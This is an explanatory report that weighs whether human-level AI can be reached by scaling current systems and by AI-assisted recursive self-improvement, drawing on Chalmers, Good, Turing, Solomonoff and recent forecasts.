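# Can human-level AI be reached by extending existing systems and letting them improve themselves? The arguments and the objections

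## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI at least as capable as an average human across cognitive work, which is anything people do mainly by thinking, such as writing, calculating, planning or learning a new job. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although they set quite different standards for what counts. It used to be a subject for speculation, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*, published by Google DeepMind, that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within the next decade.

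Much of that ambition rests on a claim with two parts. The first, extension, is that people can bring existing AI systems to human level with more computing power, more data and better training. The second, amplification, is that the systems can speed this up by helping to build their successors.

Either part of the claim, extension or amplification, could be true without the other. Engineers might reach human level by building larger models while AI contributes little along the way, perhaps because progress is limited by chips and electricity, which a clever programming assistant can't supply. Extension would then work without amplification. Alternatively, larger models of the present kind might stall short of human level but be good enough at programming and running experiments to find a different design that doesn't stall. Amplification would then succeed where extension alone would have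 failed. So evidence for one part is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, a record score by a model trained with ten times the computing power bears on extension but is only weak evidence of whether the model can do AI research.

Amplification is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI helps to make better AI, which is then better at making further improvements. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even when humans still do almost all of the work or when the gains quickly die out.

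Both parts of the claim leave open whether anyone will finish the project. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the whole line of argument, adds "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to build intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. A war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, but a discovery that larger models stop improving would not, because it would show that the ability was never there. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could be classed either way.

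### Where to set the bar

How hard the claim is to prove depends on what counts as human level. Chalmers defines it as being at least as intelligent as an average human. For his argument, he judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system with no inner experience could qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter standard. It surveyed specialists and practised forecasters about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

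No human being meets that standard. Somebody who outdoes nine in ten tax lawyers does not also outdo nine in ten actuaries, translators and structural engineers. The system in the survey is a composite of very good professionals, and it sits somewhere between what Chalmers calls AI and what he calls AI+, his label for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. (The best mathematician alive is a long way above the 90th percentile.)

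The two bars call for different evidence. To meet the lower one, a system must show the breadth of one ordinary person, who cannot draft a merger agreement but can pick up most unfamiliar tasks with a little instruction. To meet the higher one, it must cover every occupation, so it falls short if it fails at a single profession, and an impressive result that required very expensive computing doesn't count. The survey's own wording also varies. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires the system to beat stronger human performers but on fewer tasks, and doesn't mention cost.

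Another problem with "average" is that current systems are very uneven, far above most people at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues, who also define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, point out that the first system to do so will already be superhuman at many things, so we should not expect it to resemble an average person.

### Reaching it, passing it, and exploding

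People who argue about this subject often have different outcomes in mind: AI reaching human level, AI surpassing it, or an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement dramatically accelerates AI progress.

Reaching human level takes only a finite gain, so a feedback loop can get there even if each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Suppose today's best system is 15 points short of human level on some agreed scale. With its help, researchers gain 8 points in the first round, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, which closes the gap. If the gains keep halving, all the later rounds together will never add more than one further point. The same loop would therefore have failed to close a gap of 20 points, and people would have had to find the rest some other way.

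In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders rely on growth assumptions they have not supported, since such an explosion needs gains that keep compounding. One could accept this criticism in full and still expect to reach human-level AI by extending existing systems, with or without modest self-improvement.

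Passing human level lies between the two, and how hard it looks depends partly on what counts as passing it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many systems working together count, because people can copy digital systems exactly, speed them up, and pool what they learn. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so by his measure a human-level system running a hundred times faster is still at human level. That distinction would matter little to anyone who had to compete with the system.

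### How people build and extend a current system

Most leading AI systems have a large language model at their core. Developers build this model in stages, and they can extend it in a different way at each stage.

The first stage is *pretraining*. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. They feed it enormous amounts of text, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its error is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ shrinks. A training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Predicting text well can draw on broader skills. For example, tracking what a proof or computer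 program is doing helps a great deal in predicting its next line. Developers extend pretraining by using a larger network, more or better text, and more computing power.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. A scoring procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier. For example, if the task is to repair a faulty program, the verifier can run the program's tests. Verifiers are easy to write for code and for mathematics with known answers, but much harder to write for, say, legal strategy. Developers extend this stage with more tasks, more attempts and better verifiers.

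A third method is to let the finished model use *more computation on each answer*, without changing its parameters. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering, or make several attempts from which it or another program picks the best. It can then solve problems that it would get wrong on the first try, but each answer costs more.

Finally, there is the software around the model. A bare model only produces text. An *agent* is a model inside a program that opens files, runs code or searches the web at the model's request, then returns the results so the model can choose its next step. The program may also keep notes for the model or run several copies at once. An agent given the faulty program can read the code, try a repair, run the tests and, if they fail, try again. Developers can improve this software in an afternoon without retraining the model.

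Researchers combine the inputs into one measure, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year, warning that every factor is uncertain. Most of the dispute over extension is about how much capability each tenfold increase in effective compute produces, which this estimate does not measure.

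Amplification could enter through several items on the list. A system good at programming can help write training code, verifiers, practice tasks and agent software. It can also produce training data, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is already happening. Programming ability alone can't produce chips or power stations.

### The idea before there were such systems

The mathematician Alan Turing had a version of the extension idea before any AI existed. Turing (1950) estimated that a machine able to hold a conversation might need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might just write that much by hand, if they discarded none of their work. For a quicker method, he suggested building a machine like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets",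 and educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

Some of this is close to present practice. The machine's teacher would use rewards, which make the behaviour just before them more likely to recur. But Turing noticed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of them, so the teacher would also need a richer channel, such as a language. Pretraining on text before reinforcement learning addresses much the same problem. Turing's starting system was only a simple mechanism that could learn, and people would do all the redesigning. He thought the machines of his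 day were already fast enough and that the problem was mainly programming.

Amplification came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he described people putting a "good enough" machine to work on designing a better one, but he didn't specify how good it had to be. The famous version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), starts with a much more capable machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The new machine can then design a better one still, and so on.

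This argument is hard to dismiss quickly as an account of what happens after people have built such a machine, but it doesn't help them build the first one. Good believed that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to do that.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modeled the feedback with equations. He started from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for, including computer science. He thought building such a machine would first require a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the critical bottleneck and estimated was 1 to 50 years away. He also reported that two well-known programs of the time, the General Problem Solver and Eurisko, had failed to improve their own methods.

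Once human-level machines exist, people can buy more of them, and the machines can work on making computers cheaper. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let $R$ be the rate of spending on artificial researchers, in units where $R = 1$ would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. Then

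$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money buys machines. The second says that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set $A = (\ln 2)/4$, so that a community of constant size 1 doubles $x$ every four years, which was the trend he saw. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

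Because $c$ appears squared, growth accelerates so quickly that $c$ reaches infinity in a finite time, after 4.62 years if $R = 1$ and 11.11 years if $R = 0.1$. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and he identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the assumption most likely to fail. He made the more modest prediction that the community would be at least a hundred times larger within about 11 years.

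In this model, machines become cheaper and more numerous, but none becomes cleverer than the first. Ord observes that several recent models of self-improvement work similarly, with efficiency gains in place of falling hardware prices, and that what they describe is better called a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. This also means that amplification does not have to wait for superhuman AI, since a large supply of competent researchers might be enough.

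Turing began with a machine that could barely do anything, Good with one that could outdo everybody, and Solomonoff with an artificial colleague. Today's claim begins instead with products already on sale that beat most people at some tasks and fail at others. As late as 2010, Chalmers held that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. The claim combines an older idea, amplification, with a newer one, that the right algorithms, or something close to them, are already in use.

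### What the claim depends on

This report first covers what makes a method of building AI extendible, meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems, and whether a more capable system is better at building its successor, because the other questions make little sense without these two. It then covers whether more computing power, data and training can bring today's systems to human level. Some critics doubt this because they say present methods lack something human intelligence needs, and others because they say there is a proof that nobody can build human-level AI this way.

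The report then covers the evidence on amplification, including what self-improving systems have achieved in experiments, how much AI research AI systems now do, and whether progress has sped up as a result. Whether the loop would accelerate, fade or stall comes next, because that question is only worth asking once the evidence is laid out. There may be other routes to human-level AI if extension and amplification both fail, and the report covers those too. It then turns to forecasts, which are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and ends by assessing how strong the case is overall.

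## What does it mean for a method of building AI to be extendible?

Chalmers calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved versions yield more intelligent systems. He uses the idea in the second step of a three-step argument, which he calls the extension premise. The steps are that there will be human-level AI, that AI+ (AI above human level) will follow, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Because the extension premise starts from human-level AI, his argument can't simply be reused to show that extending today's systems will reach that level.

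### The step from AI to AI+

New versions of computing products soon make the old ones obsolete, and Chalmers expects the same of human-level AI. His argument has three premises:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

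It follows that, absent defeaters, AI+ will arrive soon after human-level AI, where "soon" means within decades.

Chalmers thinks the second and third premises follow immediately from the definition, so only the first premise needs support. If people can easily improve a method, they have the capacity to extend it, and improving an extendible method yields more intelligent systems.

The third premise needs slightly more than the definition, though. Human-level AI may only match an average person, whereas AI+ has to surpass everybody. Suppose a method could turn an average system into one as clever as a good physicist but could not improve it further. The method would be extendible by the definition, but it wouldn't produce AI+. Chalmers therefore needs a method that people can extend far enough to reach AI+. Drew McDermott objects that no method is extendible without limit. In a 2012 reply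 to his critics, Chalmers answers that "small finite extendibility is enough". How much is enough depends on the distance between an average person and a genius, which he doesn't estimate.

### Which methods qualify

People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that this method is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might change that. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) foresees biological minds designing more capable biological minds, but concedes that the process would be comparatively slow. The economist Robin Hanson pointed to another source of growth, the Flynn effect, in which IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers answers that 300 years of this would add 90 points, which would reach AI+ at best.

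Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a different problem. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain, so a perfect emulation of an average person would be only as intelligent as that person. Researchers might modify the emulation, or put thousands of fast copies to work on AI, but they would then be using a second method in addition to emulation.

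Chalmers considers the remaining methods likely to be extendible. If somebody wrote a human-level program by hand, people could probably improve it, as they can almost every program, though he doubts that this method will succeed. With machine learning, researchers could improve the learning algorithm and let the system learn for longer. With artificial evolution, which breeds a population of programs through variation and selection, they could improve the procedure and run it for more generations. The magazine The New Atlantis reported a talk in which he called simulated evolution the most plausible route to self-amplifying intelligence. In the paper he also counts on learning, and developers now use both of the ways he suggests to extend it, better algorithms and more training.

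Chalmers doesn't need every method to be extendible. He argues that any non-extendible method that produced human-level AI would soon lead researchers to an extendible one. His argument depends more on this claim after his 2012 reply. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that the evolution of intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck. We would be here to observe it only where that luck had held, so our existence doesn't show that the process is easy to repeat. Partly because of this objection, Chalmers demoted evolution to a secondary argument for expecting human-level AI and relied mainly on brain emulation. But he doesn't regard brain emulation as clearly extendible. His best reason for expecting human-level AI is therefore a poor reason for thinking that people could extend it, unless emulated brains help researchers find another method. It seems plausible to me that they would,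 but the definition of extendibility doesn't guarantee it.

### Starting below human level

The words "if there is human-level AI" do a lot of work in this argument. Whatever method Chalmers has in mind, it has already reached human level by the time his premises apply. For the argument to run from today's systems up to human level, it needs two replacements:

1. The method that produced today's systems is extendible.
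2. Its extensions do not stop short of human level.

The first is easier to support than anything Chalmers had in 2010, when he had to guess which method would produce a system that did not exist. Today's method is in daily use, and developers have already extended it many times. The second has no counterpart in his argument, and the definition doesn't help with it.

A method can keep producing better results without being able to reach a particular goal, as the history of aircraft shows. Engineers made propeller aeroplanes faster for about four decades by improving engines, wings and blades, so the method was extendible by any ordinary standard. But propellers lose efficiency badly as the blade tips approach the speed of sound, and aircraft needed rocket or jet engines to exceed that speed in level flight. The record of steady improvement was good evidence that next year's propeller aeroplane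 would be faster, but no evidence that one would ever be supersonic.

Whether a method is extendible depends on the range of tasks its systems can learn, as well as on how well they perform them. A method could go on indefinitely producing systems that are better at programming and mathematics without ever producing one that can learn an unfamiliar job.

Chalmers mentioned a way around the second requirement. A system well below human level might be able to improve itself or design a somewhat better successor, and repeated improvements could then lead to human level and beyond. People would have to extend the present method only far enough to produce the first such system. He did not find it obvious that anything less intelligent than a human could improve itself or design a better successor. His theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a self-improving system proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber,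 which nobody had implemented.

### Can anyone know in advance?

Whether a method is extendible depends on what would happen if people tried to extend it, so the best evidence comes from past attempts. These are a much better guide to the next step than to the tenth. That is less of a problem for Chalmers's argument, which needs only a short extension from human level, than for the claim that today's systems can be extended to human level, because nobody knows how many steps that would take.

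The history of AI gives some reason for caution about calling a method extendible. Chalmers describes "a long series of optimistic predictions by those who pioneer a method", followed by disappointment. His examples are programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, all of which he later classes as extendible. He raises this history as a doubt about reaching human-level AI at all, but it also bears on extendibility, because a method that improves only for a while can still make its pioneers optimistic.

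At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience noticed that one could also argue for a "superteacher", who would train still better teachers, and so on. Chalmers replies that we can certainly train ordinary teachers, but it isn't obvious that any simple extension of that training would produce a superteacher. Most people would agree without having tried it, because they have a rough idea of why training helps and of what it cannot change, such as the capacity of the pupil's brain. Unlike a trend line alone, an explanation of why a method works can reveal a limit before anybody hits it.

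### When each improvement costs more

Suppose that each equal gain in capability requires ten times as much effective compute. Five gains would then require 100,000 times as much as the starting system used. It is unclear whether such a method is "easily improved", because developers would know exactly what to do at each step but might be unable to pay for it.

If "easily" means only that people know how, the method is extendible, but Chalmers's second premise no longer follows from the definition and becomes a claim about money, chips and electricity. If "easily" also means that people can afford it, the premise follows again, but a rise in interest rates could then make a method no longer extendible.

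Chalmers uses "soon" to mean "within decades", which makes the problem less serious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so five tenfold steps would take five years. If investment stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the estimated rates, the five steps would take just under eight years. If algorithms also stopped improving, they would take about 28 years, which is still within decades. Steep compute requirements alone therefore don't rule out extendibility in Chalmers's sense, provided that computing keeps getting cheaper and the gains don't shrink. These estimates don't show whether five such steps would be enough.

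Some definitions of intelligence give more weight to cost. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt a definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is roughly the ability to bring about preferred outcomes. By that measure, a model that gets slightly better results for ten times the running cost is less intelligent than its predecessor. Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour, so he would call it more intelligent. His measure is better suited to asking whether a system can do what an average person can, though cost affects how many people will use it.

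### More intelligent in what way?

The definition also assumes that we can say which of two systems is more intelligent. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that talk of exponential growth in intelligence relies on ranking all intelligent beings along a single scale. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, a critic of the idea of superintelligence said that no one can usefully extrapolate the general intelligence that psychologists measure, and that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of a language model or a Go program.

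The complaint about the word "intelligence" is fair, but the argument doesn't need the word. Chalmers suggests replacing it with particular capacities that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability. A method may then be extendible for one capacity and not for another. To reach human level, it would have to extend to all the capacities that cognitive work draws on, or gains in some would have to bring gains in the rest. Chalmers treats the strength of such correlations as an open question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, and a human-centred measure is the appropriate one for a claim about human-level AI.

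### Ceilings and summits

Chalmers considers three ways extension might fail at human level. One is that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived near the upper limit, and there are few arguments that it has. Even if human intelligence were the limit, that would not prevent today's systems from being extended to reach it.

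Another is that humans are at a local maximum. If possible minds are points on a landscape, with height standing for intelligence, a method that makes small changes and keeps the improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if there is a higher one across the valley. Chalmers replies that the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, and a summit must slope down in every one of them. If each direction from a level spot were equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others, a spot with two directions would be a summit one time in four, and a spot with twenty about one time in a million. This calculation understates the chance that humans are at a summit, because real directions are not independent and evolution was pushing brains towards one. But a machine that learned its abilities by a different route need not be on the same hill as humans.

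Chalmers adds that designers can also do what he calls hill-leaping, which is to see a promising region some distance away and go straight there, as they did with the jet engine. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to show that AI+ is reachable, but a leap is a change of method, since in 2012 he describes ordinary extendibility as an instance of hill-climbing. If large language models turned out to be on a summit below human level, a leap might still get researchers to human-level AI, but not by extending existing systems.

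The remaining possibility is that people can create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further. Chalmers finds this implausible, and in 2010 such a limit would have been an odd coincidence. Pretraining now gives some reason to expect it, because human text mostly records what people can already do. Reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt it wherever a verifier can confirm a solution that no person has written. Again, anyone who raises this objection has conceded that people can build human-level AI.

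### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed an intelligence explosion as likely, about eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical. He doesn't place one article, which is mainly about consciousness. Only three of the seven wholeheartedly sceptical responses engaged his premises in detail. He was disappointed that none of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide whether the whole argument succeeds.

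The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology, which nobody has. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force without much theory, and that learning and evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours. Experience since then supports Chalmers. Developers choose the network and the training procedure, but they don't program the abilities themselves. The forum post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* notes that they build more powerful models without fundamentally understanding how they work. Aleksander's point still has some force, because people who don't understand why their method works will struggle to predict how far it can be extended.

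In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the world. On this view, superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of humans, computers and other technologies. Chalmers responds that designers can give the AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. If Heylighen is right, people would have to extend the system's surroundings along with the system, which may be slow and expensive.

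Jesse Prinz (2013) takes an extendible method to be one that people can use to create intelligence exceeding that of ordinary human brains. On this definition, a method must be able to reach that level to count as extendible, whereas Chalmers's wording requires only improvement. Prinz's main objections concern other points, and one borrows Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligence is likely, he argues, then it has probably arisen already, and its owners probably run so many simulated worlds that we are living in one. They would be likely to destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers answers that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and would pose little danger to anyone outside.

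The objection Prinz considers most serious is that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may end human life long before anyone creates a superintelligence. Chalmers readily counts these as defeaters, since he claims only that superintelligence will arrive if no defeaters prevent it.

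## Does a more capable system become better at building its successor?

People can do all the designing in the step from human-level AI to AI+. Machines take over the designing in the next step, from AI+ to AI++, as in Good's argument. Chalmers calls this step the amplification premise. It fails if more intelligent machines are no better at building machines, and it may fail if they are only slightly better. The question also matters below human level, because developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones.

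### The sequence of machines

Chalmers numbers the machines. $\text{AI}_1$ is the first AI+, and $\text{AI}_0$ is its creator, which may be a human or another machine. The difference in intelligence between them is $\delta$, and every later gain must be at least that large. So $\text{AI}_{n+1}$ is a system that $\text{AI}_n$ creates and that exceeds it by $\delta$ or more. The argument has three premises:

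1. If there is AI+, there is an $\text{AI}_1$.
2. For every $n$ above zero, if there is an $\text{AI}_n$, then absent defeaters there will be an $\text{AI}_{n+1}$.
3. If there is an $\text{AI}_n$ for every $n$, there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. The second applies to each machine in turn, so by mathematical induction the sequence never ends. The third needs a small change, because on some scales of intelligence even an endless series of steps may never reach AI++. Chalmers suggests treating $\delta$ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

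That leaves the second premise. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and this makes it a 10% better designer, meaning that the best machine it can build is 10% better than the best that people can build. Since people built this machine, the best that they can build is at least as good as it is. The machine can therefore build a successor at least 10% better than itself, and the successor can do the same.

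The proportionality thesis, as Chalmers states it, is that whenever intelligence increases, or at least increases in the right way, the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion. Under this thesis, a system that is 10% more intelligent would also be a 10% better designer.

To produce growth, the thesis also needs a takeoff point, which is a system able to build something better than itself. If the best machine people could build were only 90% as intelligent as they are, strict proportionality would give successive machines with 90%, 81%, 73% and so on of human intelligence. Chalmers thinks people are at a takeoff point for at least some abilities, including programming, but he offers this as a reasonable first impression, not a proof.

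Whether each machine improves on the last by a steady percentage also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Successive machines that score 100, 110 and 121 improve by 10% each time. On a scale that uses the base-10 logarithm of those scores, the same machines score about 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough for "far above human level" to keep its ordinary meaning.

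He also weakens the thesis so that it need only hold within one class of systems, for one size of gain, and for a limited number of generations.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

If each system can build one that is 10% better, then after $n$ generations the gain is $1.1^n$. To reach a 100-fold gain,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3,$$

so the loop needs 49 generations. Now suppose that the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total is

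$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21,$$

however long the loop runs.

| Generation | Capability if every gain is 10% | Capability if the gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.72 | 1.21 |

The second loop cannot produce an explosion, but it could be enough to reach human level. Suppose an average human scores 100 on some agreed scale. A system that starts at 85 passes 100 in the third generation, even though its gains halve each time, while one that starts at 80 levels off near 97. The starting score needed to reach 100 is a little above 82.

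How quickly the gains shrink makes a large difference. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, instead of half, capability approaches 2.65 times its starting level, and a system that begins at 40 can reach human level. "Diminishing returns" is therefore a weak objection to reaching human level until somebody estimates how quickly the returns diminish and how far the system has to go.

Steady gains don't guarantee speed, either. If each generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years, which is longer than Chalmers's "within decades" suggests. He answers that later machines will run on faster hardware. In his illustration, each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By an outside clock, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers doesn't think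 the laws of physics would allow infinitely many generations, but the early ones would still come faster and faster.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Some critics reject the argument because they doubt that general intelligence exists. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies that intelligence only has to exist in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts do. Chalmers answers more precisely by restating the argument without the word "intelligence".

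Let $G(x)$ measure how much of some ability, such as programming, a system $x$ has. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ in any system that $x$ can create. The ability is self-amplifying, starting from $x$, if it meets two conditions:

1. $G'(x) > G(x)$, so $x$ can create a system better than itself.
2. Among the systems in the chain that starts from $x$, whenever $G(a) > G(b)$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

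The first condition is the takeoff point. The second, which Chalmers calls strict tracking, is the proportionality thesis applied to a single ability. For programming, this means that a system with twice the ability must be able to create systems with at least twice the ability.

Let people be $\text{AI}_0$ and let $\delta$ now be the ratio $G(\text{AI}_1)/G(\text{AI}_0)$. Under strict tracking, the best system $\text{AI}_1$ can create is at least $\delta$ times as good as the best system people can create. Since people can create $\text{AI}_1$, the best system they can create is at least as good as $\text{AI}_1$. So $\text{AI}_2$ can be $\delta$ times as good as $\text{AI}_1$, and the same reasoning applies to each later system.

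So far the argument only gives us better and better programmers. To extend it to the abilities we care about, Chalmers introduces a second quantity, $H$, which might measure scientific ability. He requires only that $G$ *loosely* tracks $H$, meaning that for any level of $H$, some level of $G$ guarantees it. In one of his examples, a 100-fold increase in $H$ takes a 1,000-fold increase in $G$. If $G$ grows 10% each generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if $H$ grew as fast as $G$, so the looser link delays the increase in $H$ but doesn't prevent it.

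The better programmer may not need the second ability itself if it can create other systems that have it. In Chalmers's example, a talent for design is unlikely to make its owner happy, but it could help its owner create happy systems. Similarly, a machine with no social sense might build one with good social sense.

### Good at programming, and then what?

A correlation obstacle, in Chalmers's term, arises when $G$ grows but the abilities that matter don't. If $G$ is programming ability, science seems a fairly good case for Chalmers, because a system that programs better can write better simulations and analyse data more thoroughly. But it can't find out how a drug behaves in patients unless somebody gives them the drug, so scientific output might level off while programming ability kept rising.

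Social ability is harder to build into a successor. A system that excels at programming can write the code to train a negotiator in minutes, but it also needs examples of real negotiations and a way to score new ones. It may take months to learn whether an agreement was any good. Programming ability doesn't provide this information. If the scoring method is wrong, a better training program will produce a system that scores higher without necessarily negotiating better.

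*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports the worry by arguing that excellent performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about ability on other types. It also argues that obvious mistakes don't, by themselves, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. So if a system programs brilliantly but makes silly social errors, both facts are weak evidence about its general intelligence.

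Chalmers suspects that enough abilities will rise along with $G$ to make an explosion interesting. Human-level AI requires every important ability to rise, but only to the level of an average person, so it doesn't matter if the correlation with $G$ breaks down above that level. A loop that produced astonishing science but no social competence would therefore fall short of human-level AI, even though it would be an interesting explosion by Chalmers's standard.

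### Can a weaker system start the loop?

Chalmers allows that a system far below human level could in principle start the loop, but we can infer little from the human case about whether such a system is possible. Under strict tracking, the ratio $G'(x)/G(x)$ never falls as $G$ rises, so it can be lower for weaker systems. People might build programmers 10% better than themselves, while a system with half their ability could only build programmers worse than itself. There would then be a threshold below human level for starting the loop, and people would have to bring AI up to it by other means.

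Less intelligent animals have given rise to more intelligent ones, which may look like a counterexample. Chalmers accepts evolution only as an indirect example, because the more intelligent animals arose through reproduction, variation and natural selection, not through design by their ancestors.

The best-known name for a machine that starts such a loop is "seed AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he coined the term in 1998. The seed AI discussed in that exchange starts with general problem-solving abilities slightly above those of humans, and Yudkowsky agrees that this is more or less what he meant. By 2017 he preferred to ask how a system's power grows with more resources and improvements of any kind, of which self-improvement is only one. He had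 just watched Go programs improve very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

People and AI systems both take part in today's improvement loop. Ord counts this as recursive self-improvement, whether the systems edit their own files or build entirely new ones. According to Business Standard's guide *Recursive self-improvement explained* (June 2026), no AI system can yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. But AI may already be speeding up the work considerably. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, with AI assistance responsible for 80% of the acceleration. METR considers this estimate substantially uncertain.

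When people and machines work together, the team as a whole needs to be at a takeoff point, but no single machine does. Such teams already build systems better than their previous ones. A system that is very bad at choosing research questions can still contribute by writing code for someone who is good at it.

A team of people and AI is less likely to speed up in proportion to improvements in the AI, though. Suppose AI's work takes half of a project's time and people's work takes the other half, one after the other. If the AI becomes twice as fast, the project still takes three-quarters of the original time. Even infinitely fast AI would only halve the total time. The larger gains come when AI takes over more of the human half, so the returns from improving AI could increase as the systems approach human level.

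### Are the gains likely to shrink?

Chalmers describes three structural obstacles that could make self-amplification fail. Intelligence above the human level might be impossible, people might not be intelligent enough to create systems more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish with each step. Chalmers considers diminishing gains perhaps the most serious obstacle. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objects separately, arguing from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a fundamentally more powerful class.

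Chalmers argues against diminishing gains by comparing people. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average human seems small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance. If such a small difference in ability has such a large effect on what someone can design, then a 10% gain in intelligence might produce a gain of considerably more than 10% in the next generation.

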